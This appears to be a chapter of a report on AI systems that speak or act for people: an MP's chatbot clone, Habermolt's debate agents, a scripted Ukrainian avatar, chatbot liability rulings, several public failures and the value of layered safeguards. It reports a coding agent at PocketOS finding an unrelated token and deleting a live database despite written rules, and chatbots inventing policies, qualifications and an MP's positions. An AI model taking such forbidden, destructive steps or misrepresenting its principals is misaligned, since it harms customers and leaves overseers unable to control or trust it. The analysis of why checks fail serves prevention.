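In August 2025 Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, became the first British MP to launch an AI version of himself. He had received more than 6,000 messages in his first three months in Parliament, according to Miller, in *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself*. Neural Voice, a start-up in his constituency, built the AI version for free. Constituents spoke to it through a web page, and it replied in an imitation of his voice.

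Sewards used all three safeguards. He describes the controlled data in *What 'AI Mark' taught me about the realities of the new technology*. The developers started from a general model, GPT-4o mini, and gave it his stances, speeches and usual answers to casework questions. Min reported in *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot* that they also used his social media posts and past letters to constituents.

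Guardrails limited the topics the chatbot would discuss. In Newsflare's *Labour MP launches UK's 'first virtual MP' with AI chatbot*, it refused to discuss Donald Trump and had no answer on small boat crossings, but offered to pass on the user's thoughts. When a user mentioned an eviction, it suggested Citizens Advice and offered to tell the MP's team. The chatbot sent a recording of each conversation to the office of the MP, Sewards, who read every transcript himself.

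Miller, who tested the tool for The Washington Post, found it evasive but caught no mistakes. For PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*, a journalist talked to it for an hour on launch day and got more revealing answers. It repeated Labour's position on most political questions, but it also told her that Tony Blair's decision to enter the Iraq war had "significantly affected Labour's legacy" and divided the party. Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He explained that the tool was drawing on his policy positions and on other responses he had supplied while setting it up. The tool also offered relationship advice and wrote a dating profile for Sewards, who is married with children.

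A Metro reporter found a plainer error. Raconteur reports that the tool claimed Sewards opposed cutting Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, although he had voted for the cut. *Here's how MPs voted on the Universal Credit Bill* (Barber, 2025) reports that the bill halved the benefit's health element and raised its standard allowance, and lists Sewards among the bill's supporters.

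### How the answers got past the safeguards

Sewards and Neural Voice have described the guardrails only in outline, so parts of this table are inference.

| What the tool did | Why his material didn't prevent it | Why the guardrails didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a view on the Iraq war | He had made no public statement on it, and the model still had what it learned in pretraining | Labour's history was a political subject like those the tool was meant to discuss |
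| Claimed he opposed the benefit cut | His speeches and letters may not have covered the vote, or the model ignored them | Benefits were within its scope, and apparently no check compared the answer with his voting record |
| Wrote him a dating profile | The profile used suitable details, such as his enthusiasm for Leeds | The request was odd but not offensive |

The benefits answer was false, as anyone could have shown from the voting record. The Iraq answer is harder to judge. It is a common opinion about recent history, and Sewards didn't disown it, so it may well be his view. But a constituent who heard it in his voice would assume it was, even though he had not yet confirmed it.

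Defaulting to the party's position doesn't solve this. That rule would have given the right answer about Sewards and the benefits bill, but it would have misrepresented the 47 Labour MPs who, Barber reports, rebelled over the bill.

The office reviewed these answers only after the user had heard them, so it could not stop any of them. Its review had one advantage over those in Utah and at the invented shop, because the reviewer was the one person who could tell whether an answer was faithful. That also made the review hard to delegate. A caseworker can check an answer about potholes, but not one about her employer's opinion of a war. Reviewing 3,000 transcripts at two minutes each would take Sewards 100 hours.

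Reviewing also meant keeping recordings of constituents, some of whom had personal problems. PC Gamer's *UK politician unveils dead-eyed, Pixar-looking AI doppelganger* criticised Neural Voice's privacy policy for letting the company keep personal information for as long as it thought necessary.

### Tighter limits, then retirement

After the PoliticsHome test, Sewards said he would "tighten" the tool and confine it to specific local and national issues. He found that stricter limits made its conversations less useful, but loosening them even slightly risked more dating profiles. After thousands of conversations, he had restricted it so much that it responded only to key phrases. He concluded that it had saved no time. By mid-December 2025 he had retired it, citing its limited functionality, according to West Leeds Dispatch's *Mark Sewards MP halts AI 'robo MP' experiment*.

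One problem is that a topic limit sorts questions by subject, whereas fidelity depends on whether the person has stated a view. An MP may have a firm position on one housing bill and none on the next. A better guardrail would block any sentence that attributes an opinion to Sewards unless his own statements or votes support it. It would probably have stopped the answers on Iraq and Universal Credit. The tool could then have added each question it couldn't answer to a list for him, and he would have had to write an answer on Iraq only once, however many people asked.

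### How Habermolt's agents speak for their users

Sewards at least read everything his AI version told people. On Habermolt, a public website launched in 2026, agents take part in debates while their users are away. Most users never look at the results closely enough to change anything. The debates cover political, social and ethical questions, and each produces a single consensus statement. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) examines how people used the site, which Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built during a research fellowship.

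1. The agent interviews its user in a chat and decides what to record in its memory, a free-text document that it uses in every debate.
2. On a schedule that the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those for which it judges its memory of her sufficient.
3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences on her behalf. If its memory gives no clear signal, its instructions are to say that it has no clear position.
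4. Agents propose consensus statements, and each agent ranks all of them. A voting rule called the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs, selects the winner.
5. The user can change the memory, the opinion, the ranking or a statement at any time, and the site recalculates the result.

The user can also send her agent to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews her about that topic.

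Errors can enter when the agent asks a person for their views, before it has spoken for them. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a debate on banning social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Both answers are the parent's own, so checking the opinion against the transcript would not reveal the influence of the question.

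A user's ranking can also include a statement that neither she nor her agent has assessed. When an agent adds a new statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every earlier ranking, where it stays until the other agents next run.

### Opinions that resemble one another

By the time of the study, the site had 140 debates, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, using cosine similarity, on which identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745. Those that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

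Using different software didn't make the agents' opinions more distinctive. Agents that some users ran outside the site, probably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747 for similarity. Longer memories didn't help either, and were weakly correlated with more similar opinions (0.15).

The likely explanation is that a model with little relevant information about a user fills the gap with what it would write for anybody. Almost all agents in the technical safety debate had a memory that the study counts as substantial, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. The agents also decided for themselves whether they had enough information to take part, and this evidence suggests that they often took part with too little.

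Similar opinions could still be faithful, since the users may really have agreed. The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, and people who complete an interview may hold more distinctive views or choose different debates. A more direct test would be to interview users on a topic after their agents had spoken on it, and have them mark whether each opinion the agent gave was theirs.

The study's measure of whether a consensus statement represented the participants has a related weakness. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, and the site's own method scored as the most representative. But the judges were two AI models, which read each agent's memory and opinion and chose the statement that fitted them better. If the memory was wrong about the user, a statement could score well by agreeing with the mistake.

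### Few users correct their agents

Of 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied and others may not have looked, but the study can't distinguish between them. This is a serious problem for a design that relies on users to report misrepresentation. Unlike the approvers worn down by constant prompts, these users could ignore their agents altogether, because the agents could submit opinions without waiting for approval.

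Low and Duys think people don't check because the debates have no consequences. If so, users might take more care when an agent speaks for them about their rent. Or they might not check what it says until the decision has gone against them.

Several of the users' few corrections toned down claims that were too strong. One changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always" to "generally" and added an exception for national security. The site's own instructions probably contributed to the overstatement. To prevent bland answers, the site instructs the agent to open with a clear claim, never use "however" and not present both sides, so the agent drops the qualifications from a user's opinion.

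Some other users wanted to add a consideration the agent had omitted, and others couldn't follow its prose. One complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." Asking the agent for a rewrite didn't always work. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government, pointing out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

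To bring people back, the site sends each user a weekly email. A model scores everything the agent has done since the last review for the risk that it misrepresents the user, and the email starts with the riskiest item and a link to change it. This is sensible because users have limited attention, and one doubtful opinion is easier to check than 15 routine ones. But the model estimates the risk by comparing the agent's actions with the agent's memory of the user. If the agent has wrongly recorded that a user supports nuclear power, an opinion in favour of it will get a low risk score.

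There is little evidence that emails work. Low and colleagues analysed 15 written corrections, about half of which followed a single email for which they had picked out risky items by hand. Some people evidently respond, but without a comparison group the effect is unknown. Low and Duys concluded that getting users to return is at least as hard as representing them faithfully.

Even if a user returns and corrects the memory, the correction affects only future opinions. She has to find and change the earlier ones individually, and the average agent had written about 15. The site also doesn't record whether she is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking her which it is, and dividing the memory into separate entries so that the site can trace each one to the opinions it influenced.

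### When people write every word

Ukraine's foreign ministry avoided most of these problems by giving its AI much less to do. In May 2024 it introduced Victoria Shi, a digital spokesperson for consular affairs, such as passports and help for citizens abroad. The ministry's press service said that Shi's statements were "written and verified by real people" and that AI generated only the visual part, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ukraine unveils AI-generated foreign ministry spokeswoman* (2024). The singer Rosalie Nombre lent her appearance without payment, as The European Correspondent reported in *Ukraine breaks new ground with AI* (2024). Although Shi looks like Nombre, the ministry presents the statements as its own position, so nobody has to ask whether Nombre agrees with them.

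The controlled data is the script, and a human approves its exact text before publication, so the model has no opportunity to invent a policy. The remaining danger is that somebody else makes a fake video. The Odessa Journal reports that every genuine video carries a QR code leading to the same text on the ministry's website, and that viewers should distrust any video without one. A forger could copy a genuine code, so the viewer has to open the page and compare its text with what is said in the video.

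The drawback is that Victoria Shi can't converse with people. Victoria Shi can read out a new rule about passports, but a Ukrainian abroad whose case the rule doesn't mention has to contact a person. The ministry also saves little, because staff still write and check everything and the software replaces only the filming. In Ukrainian News' *AI representative of Foreign Ministry reports that she was invented by Kuleba*, the ministry's scripted replies describe the job as routine reading that leaves staff more time for journalists.

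Some critics suspected that the ministry would use the avatar for awkward subjects and keep real officials out of sight. Ihor Rozkladai replied, in an interview with Rubryka, that the ministry's online posts don't name their writers either, and that the same people write the avatar's text. His reply is a good answer about who is responsible for the words, but it doesn't fully address the criticism, because a journalist can ask a human spokesperson a follow-up question.

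An MP could use the same design to answer campaign emails, in which hundreds of constituents send identical text. The MP would approve one reply, and software would send it to all of them. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, suggests letting MPs use AI to answer mass campaigns, which took up more and more staff time during Davey's 18 months in an MP's office. If the MP approved the exact text, the reply would express the MP's view, but constituents may still dislike the use of AI. In a poll Davey cites, almost half of respondents opposed any use of AI by MPs. In a YouGov survey reported by Raconteur, only one in ten preferred a chatbot to the existing ways of contacting their representative.

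### Is a prediction a mandate?

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, wants to go much further than Habermolt and give every citizen an AI agent that votes on legislation for her. Each citizen would decide how much freedom her agent had and could step in whenever she liked. Lavi compares the agent to a hired lawyer, who has expertise the client lacks but serves the client's interests. The attraction is that people could decide on laws directly without reading every bill.

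Lavi sets aside errors and bias, since the proposal depends on developers solving them first. But one objection would remain even if the agents made no errors. As Low and Duys put it, learning what somebody would prefer is a long way from holding a mandate to act for them. Anybody with enough data can predict a citizen's vote without her knowledge, but a mandate has to come from her, for certain purposes, and she can take it back. Even a pollster who predicted her vote with 100% accuracy would have no right to fill in her ballot.

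The objection also applies to a definition of digital representation that Low and colleagues attribute to Jarrett and colleagues. Under this definition, an agent represents a person if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached if she had taken part. An agent could meet this definition even if the person had never heard of the agent.

Predicting a person's view also assumes that the view is settled. People often change their minds when they hear others' reasons, which is one of the main arguments for having a debate. An agent working from last month's interview can report what its user thought before the debate began. Low and Duys acknowledge that people who send agents may also lose practice at arguing things through.

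Habermolt's users have given their agents more authority than the pollster has. They created the agents, answered their questions and chose how often the agents should join debates. But this authority is very broad, since a user may not know about most of the debates her agent enters. Users' right to correct their agents is supposed to make up for this, but 83 of the 91 users never used it.

In reply, Low and Duys accept that agents will need new technical and social arrangements before they can act responsibly for people. They argue that this doesn't rule out the idea, because the people concerned are often absent anyway. For example, a tenants' committee may decide on a rent increase without hearing from most tenants, because gathering everyone takes too much time and money. The agents are meant to speak for people who would otherwise have no say, without replacing those who already take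 part.

This reply is persuasive if the agents only inform the people who decide. Suppose five of 40 tenants attend the meeting and the other 35 send agents. If several agents raise the cost of heating, the committee can ask those tenants about it before deciding. If it counts the agents' opinions as votes, 35 predictions can outweigh the votes of the five people present, and the committee can claim that the whole building took part. Low and colleagues themselves warn that agents that misrepresent their users could distort a decision while making participation look broad, and that the users might never notice. The committee could instead count an agent's vote only after the tenant confirms it, but it would then have to get the tenants to reply.

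## What happened when representatives overstepped, and who was held responsible?

When a representative misleads someone, its principal may blame the software, the supplier or the customer who didn't check. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have rejected such arguments from businesses whose chatbots gave wrong answers on their websites. A Chinese court was more lenient, but its case concerned a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't answering on another business's behalf.

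### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued.

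The words "bereavement fares" in this answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. That page ruled out claims after the journey, which contradicted the chatbot's answer.

Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The employee also said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

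Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also free it from liability for anything its staff told customers. Rivers took the airline to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and held Air Canada responsible for all the information there.

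He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on the linked page, but it didn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was right, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Two of the sums in the decision are each off by C$10 in the airline's favour, so the correct difference is C$670.88.

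### How much weight the decision carries

The decision doesn't bind other courts. Rivers made it from written submissions; Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* also expresses doubt that the rules on AI and corporate liability will come from a small claims court. Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools.

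Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to decide how much testing would have counted as reasonable care. It referred to its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but didn't submit the relevant part, so Rivers rejected the contractual defence. A business that produced its terms and records of careful testing would have a stronger case.

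### The German ruling on invented qualifications

A German case of May 2026 involved a better-prepared defendant and a higher court. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known on social media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, and published the judgment. In April 2025 someone had asked the company's chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment, although neither doctor had completed any specialist training. In two further answers it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that don't exist.

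Aesthetify said its supplier had given the chatbot only the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions. The association couldn't confirm this, but both sides agreed that those texts contained no false statement about the two doctors' qualifications. The website had advertised other doctors with specialist titles, so the model may have applied their qualifications to these two. If Aesthetify's account is right, the chatbot invented the titles even though its controlled data was accurate.

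Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen these answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot was a technical tool the company used to communicate with customers, not a third party. It compared the chatbot with software that assembles contracts from a user's answers, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the provider's own conduct. The judges added that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot, since it had easily fixed the fault once the association complained.

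The Hamm court was stricter than the Canadian tribunal. Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care. The German judges applied a law against misleading commercial practices and treated the false answers as the company's own breach, regardless of how much care it had taken. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two decisions as a possible trend towards strict liability for what chatbots say on a company's own website.

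The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable care. Patients considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and standards in health care are especially high, so the company should have prepared for the question before launch. The invented shop would similarly need to prepare for questions about the returns deadline and its exceptions. The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions.

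To fix the problem, Aesthetify added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that suppresses "Facharzt", the German word for a specialist doctor. Because the filter is a fixed rule, it will reliably catch that word, but it will also block true answers about any colleague who does hold the title and miss false claims that use other words.

The court ordered the company to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports that a Hamburg court also held Grok's operator liable for the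 chatbot's false public claim that an association received government money.

### The Chinese ruling and California's law

In December 2025, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court found a provider not liable for its chatbot's false information. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes how a Mr Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued the provider there for 9,999 yuan.

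The court held that the promise didn't bind the company because the chatbot was not its agent or representative, the company had not set it up to make such offers, and Liang couldn't reasonably rely on a text generator for a binding commitment. The court also considered whether the company was at fault for the false information. It found that the company was not, because it had displayed prominent warnings, completed the required security assessments and used several layers of guardrails. It also found that Liang had suffered no actual harm.

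The facts explain much of the difference from the Canadian and German cases. A general-purpose chatbot receives questions on every subject, and the Hangzhou court thought it technically unrealistic for the company to check every answer. Air Canada only had to get its own refund policy right, and Aesthetify only had to get its own doctors' qualifications right. If a university had put the same chatbot on its admissions page, Liang's position would have looked much more like Moffatt's. The Hangzhou court also expected more of services that deal with physical safety or mental health.

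A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. DLA Piper explains that the law covers anybody who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, but that they can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else shares the fault. In June 2026 DLA Piper knew of no American ruling like the Canadian and German ones.

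### Four failures outside the courts

Most failures never lead to a ruling. In the four below, the organisation suffered bad publicity or disruption, and its response shows what it thought had gone wrong. Three involve representatives: New York City's MyCity chatbot, a support bot called Sam at the software company Cursor, and Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. The fourth involves a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent didn't deal with customers, but its mistake affected them within a day.

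| System | What it had to do | Known safeguards | What failed or was missing | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity | Answer business owners' questions about city rules | Official web pages, links and a warning | No check caught wrong answers before users saw them | Stronger warning, narrower range of questions, later closure |
| Sam | Answer support emails | None that Cursor described | No handover to staff, no sign that Sam was an AI | Labels on AI replies |
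| Tessa | Help prevent eating disorders | A programme that researchers designed | AI features added later gave advice outside it | The charity took it offline |
| PocketOS's agent | Do a routine task in a test system | Written rules against destructive commands | A login with far too much power, no delay before deletion | The hosting company added a 48-hour delay |

**MyCity.** New York launched this chatbot in autumn 2023 and promised trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the chatbot told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in the city, and the third nearly always is. Shortly before the failures became public, the city's commissioner for small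 businesses mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup's tests don't show whether the errors came from a gap in the collection, a failed search or a model that failed to use the right passage.

The city kept the chatbot running, improved some answers and limited the questions it would take. In its reply to an audit, the city's technology office said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. Using the number of questions, the auditors calculated an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "room for improvement".

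The two sides similarly disagreed about user feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The office reported negative feedback of about 2.25%, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure of 71% counts only rated answers, and people may be more likely to rate an answer that annoys them. Neither figure measures accuracy, which would require an expert to check a random sample of answers.

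The auditors also got different answers to identical questions. When they asked about business waste, the chatbot first said it had no information, then gave a detailed reply when they asked again. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and chose to cut it from the budget. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

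In April 2025, Cursor's customers found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that those who emailed support got a reply from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. Users shared the reply online, and some cancelled their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and said the company was investigating a bug.

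A restricted collection of documents couldn't have supplied the right answer, because the company didn't yet know the cause. The system needed to detect that it had no answer and pass the question to staff, who could have noticed that several customers were reporting the same fault. Cursor refunded the user and began labelling AI replies, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The label gives customers a reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't make the system less likely to invent a policy.

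In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, planned to close its 20-year-old helpline and keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) reports that the company Cass had developed Tessa with researchers from Washington University. Tessa then recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat, which can make an eating disorder worse. According to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023), the charity at first denied a campaigner's complaint, then deleted the denial when evidence supported her.

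Michigan Public (2023) attributes the advice to AI features added after the researchers had designed the chatbot. Any earlier evidence that Tessa was safe therefore came from a different system, and a new model version would create the same problem in Utah's prescription pilot. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reports that the charity took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that it would replace the helpline staff. If the charity had kept the helpline running alongside the chatbot for a few months, callers would still have had somebody to talk to when the chatbot failed.

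**PocketOS.** On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's test system when a login failed. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent searched for another credential and found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

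Crane's staff had given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but nothing enforced them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model produced it afterwards in reply to a question, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

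The token is better evidence. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab lists narrower types that were available, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. He also admits that users had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume on Railway's website, but no such period when a program sent the same command. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

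The following morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Neither the firms nor their customers had any control over what had happened. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild newer reservations from payments and emails, until Railway recovered the missing data. He blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted lawyers. His own company had left the token where the agent could find it, though he says nobody there knew how much access the token gave.

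### How these failures became public

Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Journalists tested MyCity, a campaigner tested Tessa, Cursor's customers were programmers who compared notes on popular forums, and Crane published his own account. But a customer who accepts a wrong refusal from a shop's chatbot usually doesn't know there is anything to report.

Press coverage is also a poor guide to how serious or common a failure is. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has 46 press reports on Tessa. It has only three each on the support bot and PocketOS, according to its entries *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* and *Railway API*. Court rulings are selective too, because they leave out complaints that businesses settle with a quick refund.

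These cases can show how a safeguard fails and how courts respond, but not how often AI representatives overstep or whether they do so more often than employees. Nobody counts the correct answers, so ten known failures in a year could come from 1,000 conversations or from 10 million.

### Does a disclaimer or a link protect the principal?

Air Canada's chatbot included a link to the right page in its answer, but this did not protect the company. Aesthetify argued more broadly that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctor's correct profile on the website anyway. The Hamm court found no evidence for this. It thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

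Warnings helped the defendant in Hangzhou, as did its guardrails and the absence of any real loss. That reasoning fits a tool that answers questions about everything, but it is less convincing for a shop's representative, because the shop knows its own policy and the customer doesn't. A warning that answers may be wrong doesn't help the customer work out which ones are. If she has to check the returns page every time to be safe, she has little reason to ask the representative.

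An AI representative can also contradict its operator's warnings. After the first reports on MyCity, the city told users not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. The city later made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. A term that a customer has actively agreed to may carry more legal weight than small print, but the Canadian tribunal didn't address that question because Air Canada didn't produce its contract.

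Given these rulings, a principal should assume that a general warning won't excuse a wrong answer about its own prices, policies or staff. A specific warning is more useful. If the representative says, "I can't confirm whether this exception applies to you, so I've asked a colleague to check," the customer knows what is uncertain and still gets an answer.

Honouring a mistaken promise may be cheaper than contesting it. Air Canada admitted its error within three days of receiving the screenshot, then spent a year defending a claim for C$880. If the invented shop's representative wrongly promises ten £120 refunds a month, paying them all costs £1,200 a month and gives the shop a good reason to find the cause. The shop would need an exception for people who talk the representative into a promise, as Liang might have done if the Hangzhou court had ruled for him. Honouring promises also doesn't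 help customers whom the representative wrongly turns away.

### Does naming a reviewer move the blame?

GOV.UK Chat warns users to double-check every answer, which in effect makes the customer the reviewer. If an employee reviews the answers instead, little changes for the customer, who can still claim against the business. The Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible for the work of the supplier that built its chatbot, and a business would have even less success blaming its own staff. Within the organisation, however, a named approver is easy to blame. None of the failures here involved a named approver, so this danger is an inference from how approval works.

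Suppose Crane had required an engineer to approve every command. The command that deleted his database identified the volume to be deleted by a long code and didn't indicate that it held live data. An engineer who knew that the agent was working in the test system could easily have assumed the volume belonged to that system. Her approval would then be in the log, and the token, the missing delay and the uninformative prompt would look like minor details.

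In the Air Canada case, an employee was close to the error but poorly placed to catch it. On the day of the first booking, Moffatt also phoned the airline, and the employee quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed making a claim after the flight, or that the employee knew what the chatbot had written. The employee wasn't reviewing the chatbot's answer, even though a manager could cite the call as human involvement.

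Before blaming an approver, an organisation should ask whether she saw the relevant facts, had time to consider them and could refuse without penalty. It can also test whether the error was reasonable to miss by giving the same case to several colleagues with the same screen and workload. If most of them also approve it, as 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, disciplining one employee will not prevent the mistake from recurring.

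There is still a case for naming someone responsible for a representative, because faults like Railway's missing delay can otherwise stay in place until they cause damage. That person should be the manager who decides what the representative may do, what approvers see and how many cases they get each day, because she can change those things. The employee who clicks "approve" should answer only for decisions she was in a position to make.

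## Do several safeguards together protect better than one?

The manager responsible for a representative also decides how many checks to use. The usual argument for several is that one will probably catch what another misses. Extra checks help only to the extent that they miss different cases.

### The case for layers

Suppose the invented shop's guardrail misses 20% of bad refunds, and an employee who reviews the refunds it lets through misses half of the bad ones. Of 50 bad refunds, the guardrail lets 10 through and the employee approves 5 of those. The combined miss rate is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Three checks that each miss 20% would together miss 0.2³, or 0.8%.

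Multiplying like this assumes that the misses are independent, so that a bad refund that got past the guardrail is no harder for the employee to spot than any other. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, the share of bad cases that get past both checks is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

When checks rarely fail, even a modest correlation between their failures makes it much more likely that both will fail together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.298. Both fail in 1.67% of cases, 6.7 times the 0.25% expected if the failures were independent.

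### People and a checker on the same commands

Auto mode's classifier was tested on the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers in the experiment. Anthropic published enough figures to calculate how often both missed the same command.

| | Checker blocked | Checker missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

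If people and the classifier missed commands independently, about 100 commands would have got past both (910 × 116 / 1,053), but 110 did. The gap is clearer among the 116 commands that the classifier missed, where a second check was most needed. People refused 13.6% of all the commands, so at that rate they would have refused about 16 of these. They refused 6, or about 5%. Chance alone would produce a number that low less than 1% of the time, so people and the classifier probably share some blind spots. Perhaps both tend to miss commands that look routine.

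It mattered less, though, that people and the checker missed some of the same commands than that people caught so few. Even if their misses had been independent, adding people to the checker would only have reduced the commands that got through from 116 to 100. Adding the checker to people cut the number from 910 to 110.

Six refusals are also too few for a precise estimate, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, most of the 116 misses may come from one or two of them. No tester reviewed only what the classifier had let through, so the figures don't show how people would behave in that position.

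### Removing one layer at a time

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, sent 400 harmful requests to a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with different combinations of checks.

| Checks in place | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Input and output | 0.25% |
| Input only | 0.25% |
| Output only | 6.75% |
| Neither | 16.5% |

When the input check was already in place, adding the output check made no measurable difference, and one harmful request in 400 succeeded either way. On its own, the output check cut the number of successful requests by more than half, so its apparent value depends on which other safeguards are in place. The test also contained only harmful requests, which favours the input check, whereas a shop more often has to worry about bad answers to harmless questions.

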